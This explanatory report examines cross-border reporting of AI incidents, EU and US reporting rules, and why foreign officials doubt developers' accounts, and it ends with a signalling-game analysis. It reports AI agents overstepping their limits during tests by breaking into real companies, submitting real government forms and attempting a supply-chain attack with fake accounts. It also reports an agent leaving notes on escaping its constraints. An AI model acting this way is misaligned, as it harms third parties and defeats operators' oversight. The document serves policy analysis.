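# Communicating AI Incidents Credibly Across National Borders

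## What is an AI incident, and who must tell a foreign government about one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended action causes harm or comes close to causing it. For example, a chatbot might give a patient dangerous advice, or a program might break into a computer its operators never meant it to access. Foreign governments often need to be told about such events. If the company that built the program is in California and the computer is in Lyon, French officials have to decide whether to believe the company's account and whether to act on it. They rarely have access to the system or its records, and the people who do usually have money or reputation at stake in how the incident is judged. The reporting party is whoever passes on the news, whether a company, an outside tester or a government. The receiving government is the foreign government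 they tell.

Most of the cases that brought the problem to governments' attention in 2026 involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers increasingly run these models as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An agent can browse the web, run commands on a server or fill in a form. Developers and outside testers also run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A common cybersecurity evaluation is "capture the flag", where the agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers usually switch off the model's hacking safeguards to see its full ability. If the simulation turns out to be connected to the open internet, the agent can then reach other people's computers with those safeguards off.

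### Gemini's break-ins and Anthropic's visa applications

That happened to Google in May 2026. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, was testing Google's Gemini model with a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional firm. The fictional firm shared its name with a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally left the test environment connected to the internet. Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got in, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In the other two, it used login details it found in a public repository. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

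The public heard nothing about the break-ins for months. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried the story the next day. Its article, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), reports Google's position that the companies suffered no damage and that the behavior was not misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as its developers intend. Neither Sabin nor Xinhua names the three companies or their countries, so a minister reading either article could not tell whether one of them was a domestic firm.

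The other case involved a government. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications. The model sent one in May and the other 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on October 8. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them, according to an official, and that nobody had hacked its systems.

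The White House and Anthropic described the affair very differently. The White House spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported unintended actions with minimal real-world impact and left out the names of the organizations, partly at their request. Both descriptions were roughly accurate. An official in a third country who saw only one of them would judge the seriousness of the affair quite differently depending on which one it was.

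### Sharing, notifying, reporting

People in the field use several terms for passing on news of an AI incident, with different obligations attached to each. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguished these terms at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on May 14, 2026. Its slides are available as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

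The Forum defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Information flows in all directions to help everyone learn and prevent further failures. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It goes one way, typically from industry to a regulator, within a set time, and supports oversight. The Forum separates both from incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it. A foreign government could take part in information sharing, but it has no obvious place in incident reporting unless a law designates it as the authority.

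The Forum defines reporting as a kind of formal notification, but the two are worth distinguishing when news crosses a border. A notification is a quick first message that something has happened, often voluntary and usually incomplete. An incident report comes later and gives an authority or the public a fuller account, with evidence. A company can be quick to do one but slow to do the other. OpenAI has apologized to Australia for delaying notification while it investigated internally.

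The "common pitfalls" on the Forum's slides include deadlines too short for thorough analysis and information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, so it has a stake in this advice. But the point about accidental triggers has some merit, because an engineer who fears that a call to a colleague abroad will count as a legal filing may not make the call.

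### Four routes across a border

The most direct route is for the company to write to the foreign government itself. OpenAI did this when it told the EU's AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and when it told Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal.

One government can also tell another. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such warnings tend to be confidential, so outsiders can seldom see how much governments use this route. It would matter in a case like the visa applications, where Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each American agency involved. If the incident had involved a Canadian visa form instead, the Canadian government would have learned of it only if Anthropic or someone in the US government had told it.

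Outside evaluators can also disclose an incident by publishing a report. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a report on its July tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 test runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning it tried to slip malicious code into software that others rely on. It also created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

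AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is, so it was reporting partly on its own conduct. It was also part of the British state and was reporting publicly on an American company's model, so an evaluator's report is not always clearly distinct from a government's warning.

The victim may go public too. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model, but they had not discovered the source themselves. By Hoefer's account, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the department heard in early October. The police complained about the delay. A victim in this position sees an ordinary web form or login, which may not suggest that an AI agent was involved, let alone whose it was.

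Even the developer can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic missed a fourth, from January 2026, and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It says it has notified all the affected parties. No foreign ministry could have run that search, so a government that wants to know whether an agent has been inside its systems mostly has to wait for someone with the transcripts to check.

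### The European duty and its definition

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The EU's mandate, in Article 55 of its AI Act, has applied since August 2, 2025, and covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate others.

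Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents. They must report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is the Commission's AI regulator, and "as appropriate" to national competent authorities. Article 55, as set out by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, does not set a deadline in days. The Commission has published a template for the reports and has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

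Much depends on what counts as serious. The definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

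DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Every item in the definition is an outcome, and an agent that breaks into a company, looks around and leaves has not obviously produced any of them. Google says Gemini did no damage. A lawyer could invoke the fundamental-rights item when an agent accesses personal data, since EU law protects such data as a right, but most of the rogue attacks that companies have reported exposed no such data, according to Fischer and Presta. A near miss, however alarming, falls outside the definition because it has not yet produced any of these outcomes.

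Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful and think the Act's definition arguably missed the Hugging Face case too, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure went down. OpenAI did report, and the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but lawyers can still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report.

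The Commission reads the definition more broadly than Bastians and Herbosch do. Its July 2025 guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidance is not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it. Because the Commission alone enforces these duties, a developer would be rash to ignore its reading. Still, a company could ask the EU's courts to apply the Act's narrower wording, and until a court rules, the broader reading remains the regulator's opinion. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

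Many of these incidents happened in tests, sometimes with models that no customer could yet use. The legal experts in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) also question how far the EU's powers cover such cases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. If Andrš is right, developers can't safely assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it, and the definition of a serious incident becomes the main obstacle.

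### The American rules

Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout, in which an agent escapes the limits of its test. The main reporting requirements are in state law. California's SB 53, already in force, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. Both use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident as California, and as of November 30, 2026, no breakout had clearly met it.

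The federal government acted in October 2026, partly because of the visa applications. On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for the technology), declared that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. It said notification was "not optional" but, Curi and colleagues observe, gave no indication of penalties for companies that failed to disclose incidents. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned one of its co-chairs, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, to work out how developers should alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary practices for handling incidents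 during the training and evaluation of agents.

In Hoefer's summary, the practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that defeat the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. It counts even if no outsider is harmed. The agencies also define a control near-miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They exclude cases caused mainly by an adversary's manipulation, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page for the agent to read. Developers who follow the practices would preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agent did, and they could report incidents and near-misses to the three agencies.

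Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble a control incident, and that seems right, because the model had a practice form to fill in and entered a live government process instead. The applications would probably not qualify as a serious incident under EU law or a critical safety incident under California law. So the EU has a binding duty that applies to few incidents, while the US federal government has a broad definition that, for now, no statute enforces. Criminal law does little to fill this gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, and Fischer and Presta note that no clear responsible party can be found when an agent acts by itself.

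### Does anyone have to tell the affected state?

Almost all of these duties require companies to report to a regulator at home or in the market where they do business. Article 55 requires reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities within the EU. Reports under the federal process go to the US government. Fischer and Presta's account of the three state laws describes no duty to report to a foreign government.

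The closest thing to such a duty is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* explains that the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must do so as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A company in Texas could therefore have to report to Portugal because the harm happened there. This is the right principle for the problem, but it applies only inside the EU and to systems on the EU market, and it uses the same outcome-based definition. A frontier model getting out of a test environment is a different kind of case, and Article 55, which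 was written for frontier models, does not tie the report to the place of the harm.

The closest thing to an American requirement to tell a foreign government about an incident is in the task force's October statement, where the task force told Anthropic to show "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Those entities could in principle include a foreign ministry, but the task force was addressing one company about one set of incidents and did not mention foreign governments.

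None of these European and American rules clearly obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. A government outside the EU, like Australia's, hears of an incident in its own systems when the company or another government decides to tell it, and it has to read the message knowing that the sender could have chosen not to send it.

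## Why do foreign officials suspect exaggeration?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of how well it could hack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranked the model above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

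This was a warning about a dangerous ability, since no incident had happened yet. But as with an incident report, foreign officials had to judge a company's account of a system they couldn't examine. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It withheld the details of nearly all the flaws because, it said, over 99% of them had no patch yet and publishing them would have been irresponsible. Security researchers routinely withhold details until a flaw is patched, but here it meant that outsiders could inspect at most one flaw in a hundred.

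### How governments received the Mythos warning

Most of the officials who spoke publicly took the warning seriously. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to an emergency meeting, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos* reports that Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, expected "upheavals" in how people deal with vulnerabilities. The German Banking Association was soon consulting the finance ministry and other authorities, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026).

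India went further. On April 23, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met the IT minister and bank leaders to assess the risk, ThePrint reports. The heads of the central bank and the national cyber response team also attended, according to The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared of Mythos* (2026). By late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software against the model in a secure environment, and Infosys was looking for ways to patch its widely used banking system, according to officials cited in Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

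The clearest official doubt came from Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, who testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on April 30. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he said that ANSSI had no access to Mythos and knew it only from indirect accounts, which called for some caution. Setting aside Anthropic's own description, he saw Mythos more as a milestone in existing progress than as a break with the past, and he said other developers were already reaching comparable levels. He also thought a human attacker still had to run the attack as a whole. His doubt was fairly mild, and he still called the change significant.

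Other European officials mainly complained that they had too little access and information. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said there had been limited progress on this and that he would raise it again with other EU finance ministers, according to The Edge Singapore. Most of those who openly called the warning hype were American critics and Anthropic's competitors. But foreign officials also hear these accusations, and two French bodies repeated some of them.

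### Danger as advertising

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, gives a commercial reason for suspicion in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). AI companies are competing to raise enormous sums (OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026), and a company that says its model would be dangerous in the wrong hands is also telling investors how powerful the model is. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same point more mockingly on a podcast in April. He compared Anthropic's marketing to announcing that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on people, Digital Today reports. Altman had his own interest in saying so, since OpenAI launched a competing cybersecurity model on April 14, according to the Council.

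Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, gave technical reasons for doubt in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. First, the test was easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the computer. Second, open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did in a simplified setup. Third, Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus felt that the public had been "played" to some degree, though he also took the demonstration as proof that regulation needed attention. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that many smaller models were just as capable.

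Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub that brings together companies and public bodies, was suspicious even of Anthropic's decision to hold back its model. In *Mythos and Other Frontier Models* (2026), it argues that Anthropic was promoting itself more than the model, and that holding the model back fitted a "savior myth". This suspicion is hard for a company to answer, because critics could also have called Anthropic reckless if it had released the model.

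But the flaws can be real even if those reporting them have a motive to exaggerate. Campus Cyber accepted that they were real, citing British tests of the model and security patches for the Firefox browser. It concluded that Mythos was probably an advance, subject to a European second opinion, and that doubts about the model did not justify inaction.

### Warnings as lobbying

A company might also exaggerate to get laws that suit it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks said Anthropic had done more than anyone to bring about a wave of state AI laws that hurt startups. New rules can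 favor big companies because small ones often can't afford the lawyers and auditors needed to comply.

The *Financial Times* tried to measure the difference in tone by analyzing what Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had said publicly in 2026. According to Digital Today, Anthropic and Amodei used terms about risk, regulation and safety five times per thousand words, while OpenAI and Altman used them 0.6 times. Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times and OpenAI 30 times. Anthropic talks about danger far more than OpenAI does, but a company that sincerely believed its models were dangerous would talk the same way. Anthropic had also spent the spring publicizing a tool for finding vulnerabilities, which helps explain why it used that word 128 times to OpenAI's 10.

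The lobbying theory doesn't fit well with what happened in June, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Amodei was "reaping what he sowed" after "ridiculous fearmongering". If Anthropic had meant its warnings to burden its competitors, the plan backfired badly. Lobbying campaigns sometimes do, so this doesn't clear Anthropic, but it is some evidence that the warnings were not purely self-serving.

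### Warnings as a way to keep an advantage

For a foreign government, the more worrying possibility is that a warning serves the sender's country. Anthropic gave some grounds for this suspicion when it wrote in the Glasswing announcement that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". About 40 organizations had early access. None were outside the US, according to Agence France-Presse, cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, but the French Council says only that almost all were American. A European bank could reasonably conclude that its American competitors were getting a head start on repairs.

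After the June order, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). The French Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), saw the order as a step toward making it normal to cut foreigners off from digital services. Officials in Paris or London who then heard an American warning about a dangerous model had reason to wonder whether they were about to lose access to it.

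*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues against reading the order as a move against Europe. The models went offline inside the US too. Export control was probably the only legal tool available, and it is written in terms of foreigners. This explanation seems better, although Europeans lost access either way. Six weeks before the order, Strubel, speaking about foreign technology in general, had advised looking at what leverage another state has and setting aside its intentions.

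European companies can have strategic motives too. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* reports his testimony to a French inquiry. Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said its models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, and that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code because the dependence would be nearly impossible to undo. He may be right about dependence, but Mistral could also gain business if the army followed his advice.

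Foreign officials are most tempted to suspect a strategic motive when a warning accuses a rival state. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations around the world, succeeding in a few cases. It attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though the AI sometimes overstated its findings or invented login details.

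Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont in Britain, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of a break-in, such as network addresses or file signatures, that others can look for in their own systems. Without them, a defender in Jakarta could not check whether the same group had been inside their network. Outsiders also could not assess the attribution to China, because Anthropic did not publish its evidence. These omissions did not show that the account was false. The attackers relied largely on ordinary open-source tools, so file signatures might not have helped much, and a company may want to protect its detection methods. But the omissions gave people who already distrusted Anthropic a specific reason to dismiss the report.

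Beijing admitted nothing, and its foreign ministry said that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law. China's commerce ministry responded more sharply in July 2026, when the US threatened sanctions over claims that Chinese developers were copying American models. It said the American actions lacked "factual basis and legal support", according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Platformer adds that OpenAI had reportedly been lobbying Washington to restrict Chinese open models. The dispute was about intellectual property, but Chinese officials would read an American incident report against the same background.

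### Alarms that looked overstated

Officials also remember earlier warnings. The French Council cites GPT-2, a language model that it says OpenAI called too dangerous to release in February 2019 and then published six months later. OpenAI's own wording, quoted in a footnote by the Council, was milder. The company said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It then released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. But most people remember only that a company called a text generator too dangerous and nothing happened.

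On May 20, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) similarly concluded that the early fears about Mythos were looking too strong. Isaac Evans, founder of the security company Semgrep, saw a "really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called the model a real technical advance, but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would work in practice. A vulnerability researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months, if not years, and that the hard part was checking them, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that ransomware gangs were already completing attacks in under an hour, mostly without AI.

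The same practitioners conceded that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so people needed less skill to use it. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, one of Anthropic's launch partners, said it scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. It needed a lot of computing power and a carefully built software environment, but Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected those barriers to fall quickly.

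The practitioners and the policymakers were partly answering different questions. The practitioners were asking whether criminals could do much more next month than they already could, while ministers and bank regulators were asking how bad things might get and whether they had time to prepare. According to an Axios report cited by ThePrint, Anthropic had privately told top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely in 2026. That forecast covered the whole year, so six quiet weeks are weak evidence against it.

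Anthropic then complicated matters by selling a model of the same class. Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that two months after the panic, with Anthropic's valuation up, the company had added some guardrails and put the technology on the market. This was roughly what Anthropic had said it would do, though someone who had read only the headlines would have missed that. In its April announcement, the company said it eventually aimed to deploy Mythos-class models safely at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

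Retelling can also inflate a claim, so the developer isn't always to blame for the most exaggerated version that reaches a foreign ministry. In June the Associated Press reported that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. Soon people online were asking whether the model had hacked the National Security Agency, and analysts were mocking the idea, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

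The reassuring judgments made that spring also went out of date quickly. On April 30, Strubel had said that a complete attack still needed humans to run it. On July 11, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Strubel had been talking about Mythos, another company's model, so he was not necessarily wrong at the time, but a government that kept relying on his description would have been out of date ten weeks later.

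### Too little access and too few testers

These suspicions are harder to settle for a government that can't test the model. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that the BSI had not been able to try Mythos when Plattner commented on it, and relied on conversations with the developers. According to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*, *Politico* spoke to eight European cyber agencies and found them disappointed with their access, though some had apparently had a limited preview. The European Central Bank had to warn eurozone banks without the kind of briefing that Anthropic gave the Bank of England, according to ActuIA. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they were still working out secure arrangements when Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*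 appeared.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model itself, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government had "taken action based on our findings". French and German officials could rely only on Anthropic's statements and other people's tests.

Access would not have been enough without people able to use it. The French Council says France suffers from a strong "information asymmetry" compared with Britain, the US and China, and wants a European testing network built around INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* also says Europe is short of computing power, capital, frontier developers and security-focused evaluation, which leaves it with fewer people who can do this work. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, suggests combining the EU's approach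 with Britain's.

Campus Cyber reports that executives and journalists kept asking security staff what to make of Mythos. The staff could admit they didn't know, which weakened their standing, or take a position and perhaps feed the hype, since they had no solid evidence against it. An adviser to a minister faces the same choice. Calling the claim marketing is tempting because it makes the adviser sound knowledgeable and requires no access to the model.

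### Was the Hugging Face break-in a publicity stunt?

The same suspicion followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. This time a real company had been broken into, and people argued mostly over how OpenAI had presented it. The recorded doubts come from security professionals, a media researcher and social media users. None of the people quoted below spoke for a government.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's press release was a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. He wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, but OpenAI's read like the work of its marketing team. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, thought the story "a little too clean" because both companies looked good. OpenAI showed off a frightening ability while presenting itself as responsible, and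 Hugging Face got to champion openness. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, thought that describing an AI as "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the model.

Platformer, a technology newsletter whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the theory that the incident was a stunt "ridiculous". OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and law enforcement had become involved. Platformer allowed that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the gain could outweigh the risk of having models it couldn't control.

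The timing supports Platformer. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so OpenAI's marketing department can't have invented it. OpenAI's failure to notice is also less strange than it sounds. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Willison (2026) cites Martin Alderson's point that OpenAI was probably running a huge number of tests at once, perhaps on several versions of the model, so one escape could have gone unnoticed.

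Hutchins and Platformer agree on more than they appear to. Hutchins never denied the break-in. His main complaint was that OpenAI had been "completely reckless" in reducing the guardrails, running the models in badly sealed environments and watching them too loosely to stop them. He thought the publicity drew attention away from this.

### When companies play an incident down

Hutchins was partly accusing OpenAI of saying too little, and Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, but in June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he said that trusted partners had found ways around the safeguards on its models and that the company had downplayed the problem, according to Digital Today. Sacks's two accusations can both be true, since a company can exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while minimizing a specific failure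 of its own.

Companies sometimes have strong reasons to understate what a model can do. According to Platformer, OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI has promised that if it develops such a model, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked whether the models in the Hugging Face attack qualified as critical, and OpenAI did not respond. Policies like this are meant to make companies careful, but they also discourage companies from admitting how capable a model is.

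Some of the most alarming details came out through leaks. According to Platformer, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. One of them said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. When foreign officials learn such things from the press after the company has given its account, they have good reason to ask what else it left out.

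Governments have mixed motives too. Reuters reported that in the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while other parts of the US government were asking for access to its Mythos model. An American official briefing a foreign counterpart could have had reasons to exaggerate or downplay the model's dangers, depending on the official's department.

A receiving government may have to suspect the same message of both exaggeration and understatement. A company tends to gain if readers think its model is powerful and its controls are sound, so it may overstate what the model can do and understate its own fault. Anthropic faced this problem within two weeks of announcing Mythos. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that unauthorized users had reached the model through a contractor's systems on the day it was announced, according to ThePrint. Anthropic said it had found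 no evidence that the activity had affected its systems beyond the contractor's environment. Indian ministers met two days later to discuss the risk, but they could not check how dangerous the model was or how far the leak had gone.

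## What makes a report believable when its author gains from being believed?

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly in the context of job applicants, salesmen and generals. In their models, one side knows the truth, the other has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different outcomes. The simplest case is cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. A company's statement that an incident was "serious" is close to cheap talk for a foreign official who has no access to the logs. The official can still learn something from it, and the theory gives a rough idea of how much.

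### How many grades can a severity rating convey?

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the real one falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the message can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and fixed mistakes in one of the proofs, and the theorem still holds.

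A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the standard version, which applies easily to AI incidents. Let severity t lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows t. The official doesn't, and tries to match it with a response y, with a loss of (y − t)². The company wants a response of t + b, where b is its bias, so its loss is (y − t − b)². The official knows b. If b is 0.1, the company always wants the official to treat an incident as 0.1 more severe than it is.

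Fully honest reporting can't last here. If the official took every number at face value, a company with an incident at 0.5 would report 0.6 and get exactly the response it wanted. The official would anticipate this and stop taking the numbers at face value.

Two grades can work, though. Suppose the company says "low" below some cutoff c and "high" above it. An official who hears "low" knows only that severity is between 0 and c, and so responds with the average, c/2. "High" gets a response of (1 + c)/2. For the company to stick to the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two grades when severity is exactly c. Its preferred response there, c + b, must therefore be halfway between the two responses on offer:

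c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

This gives c = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two responses are 0.15 and 0.65. A company with an incident at 0.25 wants a response of 0.35. It truthfully says "low" because 0.35 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and "high" would alarm the official more than the company wants.

The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each grade is 4b wider than the one below it. With three grades, the second is 4b wider than the first, and the third is 8b wider than the first. This extra width, 12b in total, has to fit on a scale of length 1, so b must be below 1/12, or about 0.083. A company with b = 0.1 can therefore convey two grades at most. Two grades need 4b to be less than 1, so once b reaches 0.25, the official learns nothing from the company's words and should ignore them. A company with b = 0.01 could convey seven grades.

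So if a company with b = 0.1 rates its incidents on a five-level severity scale, the official should treat the scale as having only two levels, low and high. Defining the five levels more carefully won't help unless someone can check how the company applied them. "Low" covers 30% of the range and "high" covers 70%, so a low rating from a company that gains from alarm gives the official more precise information than a high one.

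If the company wants to calm the official instead, the cutoff moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the narrow, informative grade. So an official has to know which way the company leans before interpreting its rating. As the Mythos and Hugging Face disputes showed, a company may lean toward overstating what its model can do and understating its own fault. One combined rating mixes these two biases, so separate ratings for capability and fault would be easier to interpret.

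The company loses from its bias too. The official's responses always average out to the true average severity, so the company can't push them up overall, and its bias only makes the message less precise. In the two-grade case, the official's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no message and zero with full honesty. The company's losses shrink by the same amounts, so it would be better off if it could commit to honesty before the incident happened.

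### Reports that cost something to falsify

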